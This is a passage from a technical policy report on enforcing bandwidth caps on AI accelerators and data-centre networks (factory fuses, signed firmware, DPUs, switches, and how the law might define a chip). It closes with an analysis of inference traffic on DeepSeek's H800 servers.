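The monitor's 15-second interval weakens its rate alert but would not weaken a cap, which does not depend on readings. A developer could send data between two readings and keep the measured rate low until the hourly total reached 2 GB and triggered the other alert. A more precise monitor would be expensive to build, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin found it more reliable to count total volume than to watch momentary speeds.

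Some operators already limit outgoing traffic to protect their models from theft. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic includes such limits in the security measures for its more capable models. This suggests that a company can serve customers while controlling what leaves its data centres, but discouraging training requires a different limit from preventing theft. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ten-hour transfer might be slow enough to discourage training but would hardly deter someone stealing a model.

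### How far the prototype's results carry

A dishonest developer could easily falsify the monitor's readings, and it covered only the main Ethernet link and PCIe. A complete version would need to cover every network card, including those on the separate networks that administrators use to manage servers.

The models were small enough to fit on one or two GPUs, while commercial services often spread a model over dozens and combine several kinds of parallelism. The inference tests also left out common techniques such as reusing the KV cache. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect similar results on newer GPUs with faster links, and they list rerunning the tests on such hardware as the first next step.

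The researchers are less sure that every commercial workload will fit the pattern. Much of the computing at AI companies goes to experiments that resemble neither a large training run nor a public service, and the tests covered none of these. The researchers also chose their thresholds partly by eye, from graphs of a few short runs, and say the scheme would be much easier to adopt if a limit could be calculated without first running every workload.

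## Where in a server a permanent cap can be enforced

A developer could easily defeat the software monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. A permanent cap needs hardware that the owner can't easily change, which could be the accelerator itself, the board that holds it or the network equipment around it. A cap in each place covers different routes out of the chip, and an owner who finds one route slow will look for another.

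### The routes out of a GPU

In a typical server with eight H100s, data can leave each GPU quickly over NVLink or PCIe. NVLink connects the GPU to the other seven through NVSwitch chips, the switches of the scale-up network. PCIe connects it to its own network card and the server's CPU through another kind of switch chip.

Data can also leave the server through network cards attached to the CPU. BestHub's *Detailed Overview of GPU Server Architectures* describes an A100 server with eight network cards for the GPUs and separate storage cards attached to the CPU. The storage cards fetch training data and save copies of the model, and administrators also use them to log in and monitor the server. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network port, which staff use to restart the machine remotely.

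| Route | Where it leads | Typical peak speed in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | The other GPUs in the server | 450 GB/s per GPU |
| PCIe | The CPU and the network cards | 64 GB/s per GPU |
| GPU network card | Other servers | 50 GB/s per GPU |
| Storage network card | The storage system and other machines on that network | Up to 50 GB/s, shared by eight GPUs |
| Management port | The administrators' network | 0.125 GB/s, shared by the server |

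Data leaves a GPU over two fast interfaces, NVLink and PCIe, so a cap inside the GPU has to cover only those two, while a cap in the network has to cover every card and port. Even the management port can carry 1,000 times the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart propose as the limit for a whole pod. GPUs also have a slow control bus for things like temperature readings. It carries at most about 1 Mb/s, which is normally negligible but equals the entire proposed limit.

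Newer machines have the same kinds of routes under different names. niyunsheng's *gpu network constants* lists PCIe as the connection to the CPU for the H100, but NVLink-C2C, a faster NVIDIA link, for the 72-GPU Blackwell rack. A rule that capped only PCIe would miss NVLink-C2C. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes a rack with separate scale-up, scale-out and front-end networks. The front-end network brings in users' requests and other data. AMD runs the scale-up network over Ethernet, so an inspector could not tell it from the scale-out network by the technology alone.

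GPUs made of several dies also have very fast links inside the package. Whether a cap should count these depends on how the law defines a chip.

### Leaving out the link circuits

A manufacturer can design a chip without the circuits for a particular link. Nobody can add them to a finished chip, so this is the most permanent limit. It is also the most expensive, unless the manufacturer wanted such a chip anyway, because it requires a new chip design and new masks to print it.

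NVIDIA's L40S is a data-centre GPU without NVLink, according to BestHub's *Decoding GPU Server Topologies*. Companies can therefore sell such a GPU, but a specification sheet doesn't show whether the NVLink circuits are missing or only disabled. To find out, a regulator would need the manufacturer's design files or a laboratory examination of a sample.

The L40S still has PCIe, so an owner can attach a network card to each one and build a cluster of any size. The lack of NVLink hurts inference more than it prevents clustering, because tensor-parallel traffic for a model too large for one GPU would have to go over PCIe, which is several times slower.

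The designer can't also leave out PCIe, because the chip needs it to receive weights and prompts and to send out answers. Removing its circuits would close that route completely, so PCIe needs a speed limit instead.

### Blowing fuses at the factory

Chips contain microscopic fuses that the factory can set with a pulse of current. Each fuse stores one bit, and the chip reads these bits at startup to determine which of its parts to leave off. A fuse can't be reset, so a maker can add restrictions to a finished chip but can't remove them.

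NVIDIA's export-tier chips, which have fewer active NVLink connections, are the best example. The A800 has eight and the A100 has 12, according to the trade site ALLPCB. By the same arithmetic, the H800 has eight of the H100's 18. Allen described NVIDIA blowing fuses on finished A100s in testimony to Congress, but NVIDIA has not published its method for the A800 or the H800.

How permanent the limit is depends on how the chip uses the fuse. If the fuse directly controls the circuit that powers a link, no software can turn the link on. If firmware reads the fuse and then decides which links to start, the limit is only as strong as the protection against altered firmware. Both designs run at the same speed, so a buyer or testing laboratory can't tell them apart by measuring it.

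Fuses cost the maker almost nothing per chip. With fuses, one design can supply several products, and a chip with a defective link can be sold in a cheaper product instead of being discarded. Manufacturers call this sorting "binning" and rely on it heavily. The H100 has 144 processing units on its die, of which NVIDIA enables 132.

A chipmaker may also have a commercial reason to want limits. O'Gara and colleagues note that customers have bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, breaking NVIDIA's terms of service. A fuse that made such clusters impractical would protect sales of the expensive data-centre models.

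The main weakness of fuses is that they usually switch off whole connections. One NVLink connection on an H100 carries 25 GB/s in each direction, 25 times what BIS's 2023 example allowed a set of 256 chips to exchange with the outside. PCIe can be limited to lower speeds, because a PCIe connection has up to 16 parallel lanes that can also run at the speeds of older generations. A single lane at the oldest speed carries 250 MB/s. Seventy-two GPUs with one such lane each could still send 18 GB/s, 18 times BIS's figure and 144,000 times the limit Scher and Thiergart calculated.

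NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a 2021 card for cryptocurrency mining, used the A100's die but had a severely reduced PCIe connection of about 1 GB/s in each direction. Mining needs little communication, so the reduction didn't matter to buyers.

### Slowing a link inside the chip

A stricter cap needs a rate limiter, a circuit that holds data back. In one common design, each transfer uses up credits that refill at a fixed rate, and when none remain, the next transfer waits. Fuses could permanently set that rate at the factory, to almost any value the regulator chose.

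The circuit would probably be small. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated several ways of slowing an A100, including credit-based limits, and estimated that the extra logic would need under about 10,000 flip-flops, which each store one bit. An A100 has tens of billions of transistors. They limited the GPU's internal memory system, not its links to other chips, so their result supports the estimate that a link limiter would be small but doesn't test whether it would work.

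They also designed their limits to switch on and off while the chip is running, to slow an AI system that misbehaves. They object to static limits because these leave a chip unable to run frontier AI. That is a fair criticism of caps on computing speed, but a cap on links between pods is meant to avoid that problem.

A fixed limit on PCIe would leave NVLink uncapped for the chips that share a model, but it would also slow data that never leaves the server. For example, inference software sometimes moves intermediate results from the GPU to the CPU's memory to free up space, and those results would have to cross the capped link. The owner could also use the uncapped NVLink connections to build a larger scale-up network. To prevent that, the chips would need to recognise approved peers, as in a fixed set.

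### Writing the limit into signed firmware

Firmware can set the speed of both NVLink and PCIe, and a chip can be built to run only firmware that its maker has signed. The limit then lasts until the holder of the signing key issues firmware that changes it. The maker could raise the limit by mistake, under commercial pressure or on a government's orders, so the permanence of a firmware cap depends on the maker's policy.

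According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters that track how much data crosses NVLink and PCIe. The RAND report on hardware mechanisms suggests adding logic that would enforce a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers using the existing counters the cheapest way to build on-chip metering but the weakest against an adversary, because they were made for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them.

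Firmware can also be updated on chips that customers already own. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests that early operating licences could be added to exported chips through firmware updates, as an extra precaution where the risk of smuggling is high. But an owner can decline an update that makes the chip slower. CNAS's longer-term design therefore includes a security module that stops the chip from working unless its firmware is valid and up to date. The module has to be built in at the factory, so it can't be added to older chips.

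CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Developing features that could resist such an attacker would take far longer than writing the limit.

NVIDIA tried a limit of this kind in 2021, when it slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its consumer GPUs. The limit relied on a check between the driver, the firmware and the chip. A few weeks after the first of these cards went on sale, NVIDIA accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit.

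### The scale-up switch and the baseboard

In servers with NVSwitch chips, all NVLink traffic between GPUs passes through those chips. A manufacturer could cap this traffic by selling a switch with fewer or slower ports, or by limiting bandwidth in the switch's firmware. Either cap would cover NVLink but not PCIe. The owner could also replace the switch, unless the GPUs were built to work only with approved switches.

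The number of ports on each switch chip already limits the size of a pod. In NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell rack, each switch chip has 72 ports, one for every GPU. A second layer of switches could connect several racks, so a manufacturer who wanted to make the limit permanent would have to prevent that too. Some servers have no scale-up switch to restrict. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* distinguishes these designs, in which the accelerators connect directly to each other, from those with NVSwitch chips.

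The baseboard is the circuit board that holds the GPUs. Its wiring determines which of the GPUs' links are connected, so a manufacturer could build a board with no external NVLink connectors and only a few PCIe lanes. In the usual eight-GPU H100 server, NVLink already connects only the GPUs on the same board, so the servers need network cards to work together.

Redesigning a board costs much less than redesigning a chip. However, the GPUs in these servers are removable modules, so a limit built into the board no longer applies to them if someone moves them to another board. Soldering the GPUs to the board would strengthen the limit but make a failed GPU much harder to replace.

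### The network card

Limits at the network card, where data leaves the server, fit the purpose of the proposals better because they slow traffic between pods without affecting NVLink. Every card needs the same limit, including the storage cards, or the owner will use a card without it.

A data processing unit (DPU) is well suited to enforcing a permanent cap because it has its own processors and memory. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 handles networking, storage and security traffic at 400 Gb/s, according to NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero-Trust Multi-DPU*. It can also act as the server's router, in which case its software decides where each packet goes and could delay or discard any that exceed a quota.

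The limit has to come from software or a dedicated circuit on the card, because a slower port setting would not be enough. The slowest setting AMD lists for its Salina DPU is 10 Gb/s per connection, 10,000 times the strictest proposed cap.

Cloud companies already use DPUs to control servers that they rent out. In the arrangement NVIDIA calls "Zero Trust", the company manages the DPU separately from the server, so a customer with full control of the server can't change the network rules. A governance cap needs the same separation, but it has to restrict the data-centre operator. The operator normally holds the keys to the DPU, so an outside body would have to hold them instead.

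In 2026 the engineering company Amodo built a prototype of this kind, which uses DPUs to limit bandwidth at the level of the tray, the removable drawer of a rack that holds a few accelerators and their CPUs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who were working on their software version at the same time, call the prototype a success and say it supports the case for interconnect limits. They describe it only briefly and don't report speeds, cluster size or any attempts to circumvent the limit.

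The tray is a sensible place for the limiter when the pod is a single rack. Each tray in NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell rack holds four GPUs, which connect over NVLink to switches elsewhere in the rack without going through a network card. Limiting the tray's network cards would therefore slow traffic to other racks but leave all 72 GPUs connected to each other at full speed.

The prototype makes it plausible that equipment already on sale can limit bandwidth. It provides little evidence about whether the limit would hold if an operator swapped the DPU for an ordinary card or ran a cable past it. Amodo has also built a physical network tap, which copies the traffic so that a verifier can examine its content. A tap gives the verifier more information than a bandwidth limit does, but developers have to trust the verifier with much more.

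### The data-centre switch

The last place for a cap is the network outside the servers. A switch can limit the speed of each port, or the operator can install fewer or slower links. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric* describes a common layout in which servers connect to "leaf" switches and the leaf switches connect to each other through "spine" switches. In its example, four eight-GPU servers connect to the leaf switches through 32 links of 400 Gb/s, and another 64 links connect the leaf and spine switches.

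The cap has to apply at the leaf ports or closer to the servers. Cutting the links to the spine would mean checking only a few switches, but it could miss the traffic that matters most. SemiAnalysis lists most eight-GPU servers as "8-rail optimised", a layout similar to DeepSeek's, in which each GPU in a server connects to a different leaf switch. When copies of a model average their gradients, each GPU exchanges data mainly with its counterparts in other servers. Those counterparts share its leaf switch, so much of that traffic never reaches the spine.

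Lucid Computing proposes putting a traffic shaper, a device that slows data to a set rate, where each 72-GPU pod joins the wider network. It suggests a cap of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. It estimates that a pod could read at most about 450,000 tokens of text per second, or 1.8 MB/s at four bytes per token. Allowing for network overhead and image-heavy work raises the estimate to 30 to 60 MB/s, so the cap is at least twice the estimated need. Lucid Computing says that an AI system generated this analysis. The design has not yet been built or tested.

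The same design restricts which pods can communicate as well as how fast. A router assigns incoming requests to pods at random, and pods accept requests only from the router. To pass results from one pod to a particular other pod, a developer would have to send them many times before they reached the right one.

This protection would reduce the operator's flexibility. A pod could only answer requests, so web searches and other tools a model uses would have to run outside it. Lucid Computing expects this to be easy for ordinary text services but disruptive for researchers who debug programs or fine-tune models inside the pod.

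A cap set on a switch port is also the easiest to change, since the data centre's own staff can reset it in seconds. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch, because an inspector can see its position. Lucid Computing suggests that two rival parties could each supply a shaper, with the two installed in series. Traffic would then move at the lower of the two limits, so one party alone could not raise the speed by tampering with its own device.

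### The options compared

| Enforcement point | Routes it covers | How long it lasts | Who could change it | Cost to the maker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits left out | Only the missing link | Life of the chip | Nobody | A new chip design | L40S, sold without NVLink |
| Factory fuses | NVLink, PCIe or both | Life of the chip, if firmware can't override them | Nobody, or whoever can alter the firmware | Very low | A800 and probably H800 |
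| Signed firmware | NVLink, PCIe or both | Until the next update | Holder of the signing key | Low, but high if it must resist attack | NVIDIA's 2021 mining limit |
| Scale-up switch | NVLink | Until someone replaces or updates the switch | The switch maker or the owner | A new switch or new firmware | 72-port switches in Blackwell racks |
| Baseboard | NVLink and PCIe wiring on the board | While the GPUs stay on the board | An owner who moves the GPUs | A new board | Eight-GPU H100 boards |
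| Network card or DPU | Traffic through that card | Until someone replaces or reprograms the card | Whoever controls the card | None for the chipmaker; the operator buys cards | Amodo's prototype |
| Data-centre switch | Traffic through that switch | Until someone changes the settings or cables | Network staff | None for the chipmaker; the operator buys equipment | Lucid Computing's design, not yet built |

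A well-equipped laboratory might defeat any of these limits, though changing the silicon would generally be harder than changing a board or a cable.

### Fitting caps to chips already in use

Limits in network equipment can apply to chips already in use because the chips stay the same. An operator can install new cards or switches, rearrange the cables and start within weeks or months. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of ways to build governance rules into AI hardware, therefore treats retrofitted hardware separately from hardware built into the chip and includes repurposing the network card among its design options.

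These limits need inspection because a GPU behind a slow switch is still fast, and its owner can undo the cap by plugging it in somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart call for random visits, security cameras, and supply chain checks that nobody has tampered with the approved slow cables to make them faster. Lucid Computing adds an inspection inside each server for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. An inspector who checked only the main network could miss the storage and management connections.

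A limit built into the silicon stays with the chip even if it is smuggled or resold, so nobody has to visit the data centre to check it. A regulator still has to trust the maker or have a laboratory test samples before sale, as the January 2026 export rule already requires for a chip's declared speeds. The limit also doesn't affect chips that companies bought before it was introduced.

No one can change a limit built into the silicon after the chip is sold. If the limit is too high, the regulator can tighten it only on later products. If it is too low, the chip will serve models badly for the rest of its life, even if governments later decide that the limit was unnecessary. A regulator who is unsure of the right number therefore has good reason to start with network equipment, where a mistake can be fixed by changing the settings.

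*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes international mechanisms for pausing AI training, considers limits on the chip and limits that regulators impose on data centres from outside. It concludes that both kinds would need to be verified, and that governments should use them only alongside measures that track total computing power. That advice makes most sense for network equipment, where an undeclared cable could bypass the cap without leaving a trace in the chip.

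## What counts as one chip when several dies share a package

A rule that allows 1 GB/s "per chip" has to make clear what a chip is, because a limit fused into the hardware at the factory cannot be changed later. NVIDIA sells the Rubin GPU as one product, but its package holds two large pieces of silicon, called dies. The rule could allow 1 or 2 GB/s for each Rubin GPU, depending on whether the regulator counts packages or dies.

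Chipmakers combine dies because a single die is already close to the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print at once (about 850 mm²). *Hecaton* (2024), a design for training language models on multi-die packages, adds that the newest manufacturing processes yield fewer working chips, which also favours smaller dies. The cheapest way to connect dies is through wires in the package's organic base, but these carry relatively little data. A layer of silicon beneath the dies carries much more but, according to *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), costs much more.

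NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU, the generation before Rubin, joins its two dies with small silicon bridges. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a report on a dismantled GPU, found two dies close to the reticle limit and eight stacks of memory. Tirumala and Wong (2024), presenting the design for NVIDIA, gave the bandwidth between the dies as 10 TB/s, counting both directions. NVLink carries 1.8 TB/s, also counting both directions, so data can move between the dies 5.6 times as fast as it can leave the package over NVLink. NVIDIA describes the pair as functioning as a single accelerator, so a programmer doesn't have to manage two.

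Rubin also has two dies connected by what NVIDIA calls its High-Bandwidth Interface. NVIDIA's description of the Rubin GPU doesn't include this link's speed. If it matched Blackwell's 10 TB/s, it would be about 2.8 times as fast as Rubin's NVLink connections at the 3.6 TB/s listed in that description, or 3.3 times as fast at the 3 TB/s in NVIDIA's revised specifications.

### Five places to draw the line

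A regulator could define a "device" as anything from a die to a whole rack. The computing power of each option is easiest to compare in TPP, the export rules' measure of computing speed. Tirumala and Wong list Blackwell at 20 petaflops, or 20,000 trillion operations per second, in 4-bit arithmetic. The export rules don't count the half of that speed that comes from skipping zeros. Multiplying the remaining 10,000 by 4 bits gives a TPP of 40,000 per package.

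| Boundary in a 72-GPU Blackwell rack | GPU dies inside | TPP inside | Main traffic that a cap there would slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1 | 20,000 | Between the two dies of one GPU |
| Package | 2 | 40,000 | NVLink between GPUs |
| Module | 4 | 80,000 | NVLink between modules |
| Server tray | 8 | 160,000 | NVLink between trays |
| Scale-up network | 144 | 2,880,000 | Network cards between racks |

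NVIDIA calls the module in this rack a Superchip, which has two GPUs and one CPU on a shared board. Modules and trays make poor legal units because their size varies between products. NVIDIA sells Rubin GPUs in groups of four, in groups of eight and in full racks, so a cap "per server" would allow each GPU in a group of four twice as much bandwidth as each GPU in a group of eight.

The cap fits the purpose of the proposals only if it applies at the boundary of the scale-up network. A strict cap on each package would also slow NVLink traffic inside the pod, so any model too big for one GPU would run badly, even for inference.

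NVIDIA's own terminology doesn't settle what counts as one chip. The company writes that the 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack act as "a massive GPU" and describes the data centre as the unit of compute in its Rubin generation.

### The same cap on three packages

Suppose every die has a TPP of 10,000 and the law caps outgoing bandwidth at 100 GB/s. Three manufacturers sell packages with one, two and four of these dies respectively, and the dies communicate freely inside each package. If the cap applies per package, each product gets 100 GB/s. If it applies per die and the dies can pool their allowances, the four-die package gets 400 GB/s.

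| Dies in the package | TPP inside the uncapped boundary | Outside bandwidth, cap per package | The same, per unit of TPP | Outside bandwidth, cap per die | The same, per unit of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 GB/s | 10 MB/s | 100 GB/s | 10 MB/s |
| 2 | 20,000 | 100 GB/s | 5 MB/s | 200 GB/s | 10 MB/s |
| 4 | 40,000 | 100 GB/s | 2.5 MB/s | 400 GB/s | 10 MB/s |

The cap per die favors the largest package, which has the same outside bandwidth per unit of computing power as the others but four times as much computing power connected by links that the law doesn't cover.

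The cap per package seems to give small packages an advantage, since 64 dies would have 6.4 TB/s of outside bandwidth in single-die packages and only 1.6 TB/s in four-die packages. Whether the extra bandwidth helps depends on the traffic. In a mixture-of-experts model spread over all 64 dies, the traffic between experts grows with the number of tokens, and nearly all of it has to leave the package. Single-die packages would move that traffic almost four times as fast.

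Gradients behave differently because their size doesn't depend on the size of the package. Suppose each package holds a full copy of a model with 20 billion weights, and the developer divides the same batch of text among the same 64 dies. A gradient takes up 40 GB at two bytes per entry, so every package needs 0.4 seconds to send it under the per-package cap. The single-die design gains nothing from its extra total bandwidth because it has four times as many copies to synchronise. Under the per-die cap, the four-die package would need only 0.1 seconds.

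A regulator could also apply the cap to every connection leaving a die, including those to its neighbours in the package. All three products would then have 10,000 TPP inside the uncapped boundary. This would remove the advantage of large packages, but also the reason to build them, and it would favour any company that could make a bigger die.

### How the export rules add up dies

American export law counts the whole package as one chip. In the 2023 rule, BIS defines TPP as a sum "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit", and it refers exporters to an existing list of examples of integrated circuits. That list includes multichip circuits, in which several dies share a common base. Blackwell's two dies, with a TPP of 20,000 each, therefore count as one chip with a TPP of 40,000.

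For performance density, which is TPP divided by silicon area, the rule counts "all die area of logic dies" made with non-planar transistors. Exporters asked how this applied to packages with mixed contents, and BIS answered in December 2023 in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023):

- Each non-planar logic die in the package counts, including any memory circuits built into it.
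- If the maker stacks logic dies on top of each other, every level counts.
- Dies with older, planar transistors don't count.
- Stacks of high-bandwidth memory don't count.

Doubling the number of identical dies doubles both TPP and area, so density stays the same. A designer can lower the density by adding non-planar logic that does little computing. For example, a 400 mm² die with a TPP of 2,300 has a density of 5.75, which puts it in the lower controlled tier. Adding a second 400 mm² logic die that only moves data would reduce the density to 2.9 and take the package out of both tiers. The second die would also provide room for more links, and neither tier limits bandwidth.

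Exporters add up the TPP of dies within a package, but not across packages. BIS says the rule covers a computer or circuit board if it contains integrated circuits "any of which" meets the thresholds, so exporters check each circuit separately. Four dies with a TPP of 1,500 each would total 6,000 in one package and fall into the upper tier. If each die had its own package on the same board, none would reach even the lowest threshold of 1,600, despite fast links between them.

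*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains that the export rules control high-bandwidth memory under a separate paragraph, which doesn't apply once the memory shares a package with logic. The memory's status then depends on the TPP and density of the whole package.

Dies and packages often come from different companies, which makes limits on whole packages hard to enforce. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a customer could order dies with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors, the level at which a factory was supposed to become suspicious. The customer could then hire another company to assemble them into a package above the legal thresholds. The rule therefore required factories to obtain a licence for many advanced dies unless an approved designer or packaging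 company was involved.

A cap on each package would have the same problem. The factory that prints the dies may not know how many will go into each package, so an inspector would have to check the packaging company too.

The bandwidth definitions have also moved towards treating the package as a single unit. The surviving 2023 test in category 3A991 counts traffic "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories", so Blackwell's 10 TB/s link between dies would count if each die were an integrated circuit, but not if the whole package is one. The January 2026 rule is clearer because it expressly excludes connections to other chips in the same package.

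### Designs that strain the definitions

Factories normally print dozens of dies on a disc of silicon, the wafer, and cut them apart. The American company Cerebras leaves them connected and sells almost the whole wafer as one "wafer-scale" processor of about 46,000 mm², as much silicon as 57 H100 dies. A cap per die or per package would apply to this processor only once and would not limit communication inside it. Tesla's Dojo system instead put 25 separately cut dies on a wafer-sized carrier. A cap on every link leaving a die would have severely restricted Dojo without affecting communication inside the Cerebras processor.

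The TPP rule works better here because it counts all the computing power on the wafer. Even with a twentieth of the H100's performance density, a processor of that size would have a TPP of about 45,000, more than nine times the upper threshold.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that NVIDIA was developing the B30A, a chip for China with one Blackwell die instead of two. It would have about half the computing power of the dual-die B300, an improved Blackwell, but would keep high-bandwidth memory and NVLink. In November, the White House said it wasn't interested in selling Blackwell chips to China at that time.

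Halving the package halves its TPP but leaves its density unchanged. The B300 performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 60,000, so the B30A, with half the package, would have had about 30,000. That is above the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for lenient review. One die of the original Blackwell would be just under the ceiling at 20,000, with about 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth against a limit of 6.5 TB/s. But the rule also ties exports of a product to China to the amount of that product sold in the United States, so a version made only for China would have an allowance of zero.

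If a cap limited bandwidth per package, two B30As would have twice the outside bandwidth of one B300 for the same computing power, but their dies would have to exchange data over NVLink instead of the B300's 10 TB/s link between dies. The two B30As would be better for a buyer who wants to spread a mixture-of-experts model over many packages, while the B300 would be better for a buyer whose model fits inside it.

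Chipmakers have begun to put the parts that turn electrical signals into light in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA's 2026 products have these parts in an Ethernet switch, which Wccftech lists among the chips of the Rubin platform, but not in the GPU. If a GPU had them, its die would send data electrically to an optical die in the same package, and a fibre would carry it to another GPU. A maker could argue that the first step is a connection within the package and therefore exempt under the 2026 definition. To prevent this, a rule would have to count all data that crosses the package's edge by any route, including fibre.

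In 2025 NVIDIA announced that its product names would count dies instead of packages from Rubin onwards, as the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood records in his notes on the chip. It therefore called the planned rack Vera Rubin NVL144. NVIDIA has since gone back to counting packages and calls the rack NVL72. A law that allowed pods of up to 72 "GPUs" would permit a full rack under the current name but only half a rack under the 2025 convention. BIS's 2023 example of 256 accelerators could likewise mean 256 Rubin packages or 128.

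### Limits that don't depend on the package

One way around the problem is to cap outside bandwidth per unit of TPP. A maker then gains nothing by dividing the same dies among packages differently, because the allowed bandwidth grows in proportion to computing speed. But this is the same as the pooled cap per die in the example above, so it also lets large packages exchange gradients faster.

A ceiling on the ratio could also ban weaker chips while allowing stronger ones. The H100 has about 57 MB/s of NVLink bandwidth per unit of TPP, Blackwell has 45, and the much weaker H20 has 380, so a ceiling of 60 would ban only the H20 of these three. Makers could raise their bandwidth allowance by improving low-precision arithmetic. The B300's TPP is 50% higher than the original Blackwell's because its 4-bit operations are faster, although it is no faster at the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have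 traditionally used for training.

Combining several measures might work better than any single ratio. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) compares many possible chip designs running language models. Adding limits on a chip's architecture to the limit on computing speed narrowed the spread in performance among compliant designs by a factor of up to 42.4. The study covers inference, so a regulator would need similar work on training across packages before setting limits.

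Another approach is to cap the total TPP of all dies connected by links faster than a set speed. An inspector would start from one die, follow every such link from die to die, and add up the TPP of all the dies reached. The total would be the same whether the same dies were in one large package or in several small ones joined by fast links, and wafers and optical connections would need no special treatment.

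The law already limits total TPP, regardless of how the chips are connected. One example is the November 2026 limit on data centres that serve Chinese companies. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* set another, allowing a single buyer 26.9 million TPP per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The exception was part of a wider framework that BIS said in May 2025 it would rescind.

A total for connected dies has to define "full speed", and an owner could get around the definition by running many slightly slower links side by side. An older export category for equipment that joins computers has this weakness because it applies only above 2 GB/s "per link", so ten links at 1.9 GB/s would fall outside it. The inspector would therefore have to add up parallel links and check that nobody moved the cables afterwards. The approved lists of a fixed set would help with the cable check.

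A fixed TPP total also allows fewer chips with each generation. BIS's 256 accelerators would come to about 4 million TPP if they were H100s. The same total allows 101 Blackwell GPUs but only 28 Rubins, counting each Rubin at the 35 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic that Lockwood lists. Total memory also falls, from about 20 TB on the H100s to 8 TB on the Rubins. The six-trillion-weight model in Lucid Computing's example takes up 12 TB, so it would fit on the H100s but not on the Rubins.

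## Serving large models on bandwidth-limited chips

Whether capped chips can still answer users' requests depends on which links the cap slows. The H800's cap slowed the connections between GPUs running one copy of a model together, while a fixed set slows only traffic leaving the pod.

The H800's mild bandwidth cap appears to reduce serving performance only slightly. Capping every link strictly enough to stop frontier training would also severely impair inference on large models. A strict cap only on the links leaving a pod would impair inference much less, provided that the pod can hold the whole model and its stored context for each conversation.

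### Reading prompts and writing answers

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the GPUs process all the tokens of a prompt at once, so their computing speed usually limits the speed of this phase. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. They store intermediate values for all earlier tokens in the KV cache, so they don't have to recompute them at every step.

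Each decode step reads the model's weights and the KV cache from memory but does the arithmetic for only one new token per user. Memory bandwidth therefore usually limits decode speed, leaving much of the chip's computing power idle. Somala's *Ban the H20*, which argues for tighter export controls, estimates that GPUs use about 10% of their peak computing speed during decode, compared with 30 to 50% in training.

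Operators use memory more efficiently when they serve many users in one batch, because reading the weights once produces a token for each user. But each user's text then appears more slowly. InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), a SemiAnalysis benchmark, therefore reports both tokens per second per GPU, which largely determines the cost of a token, and tokens per second per user.

The links between chips can become the bottleneck when GPUs that share a mixture-of-experts model send every token to its experts, or when operators run prefill and decode on separate GPUs and must move the KV cache from one group to the other.

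### A day of traffic on DeepSeek's H800s

DeepSeek published statistics covering 24 hours of its V3 and R1 services in late February 2025. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial repost, reports that the services used an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800s. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost $87,072. The servers processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, for an average cost of about 11 cents per million input and output tokens combined. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

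Each decode server generated 14,800 tokens per second, as Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* also reports. Each prefill server processed about 32,200 tokens per second, not counting tokens whose KV cache was already in storage. Dividing the day's totals by these rates gives about 131 decode servers and 96 prefill servers, which matches the reported average.

V3's weights take up 671 GB at one byte each, slightly more than the 640 GB of memory in an H800 server. DeepSeek therefore spread each copy of the model over several servers, 18 of them for decode.

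The traffic this creates follows from the model's design. Zhao and colleagues count nine experts per token, the eight that the model selects and one that every token uses. As in training, each of a token's 7,168 numbers takes three bytes for the round trip to an expert. If all nine experts are on other GPUs, V3's 58 mixture-of-experts layers create

$$58 \times 9 \times 7{,}168 \times 3 \text{ bytes} \approx 11.2 \text{ MB per token}$$

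Each GPU also hosts experts for tokens from other GPUs, so on average it sends about 11.2 MB and receives the same amount for every token it writes. The table applies this figure to three measured decode speeds. The H100 and Blackwell speeds come from LMSYS, a research organisation that publishes tests of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

| System | Tokens per second per GPU | Expert traffic in each direction | Share of the H800's usable NVLink (160 GB/s) | Share of a 400 Gb/s network card (50 GB/s) |
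|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's H800 servers | 1,850 | 21 GB/s | 13% | 42% |
| H100 servers | 2,785 | 31 GB/s | 20% | 63% |
| 72-GPU Blackwell rack | 13,386 | 150 GB/s | 94% | 300% |

DeepSeek spread the experts over 18 servers, so most of the traffic crossed the network cards and the slower NVLink barely affected decode. At DeepSeek's speed, even those cards had spare bandwidth.

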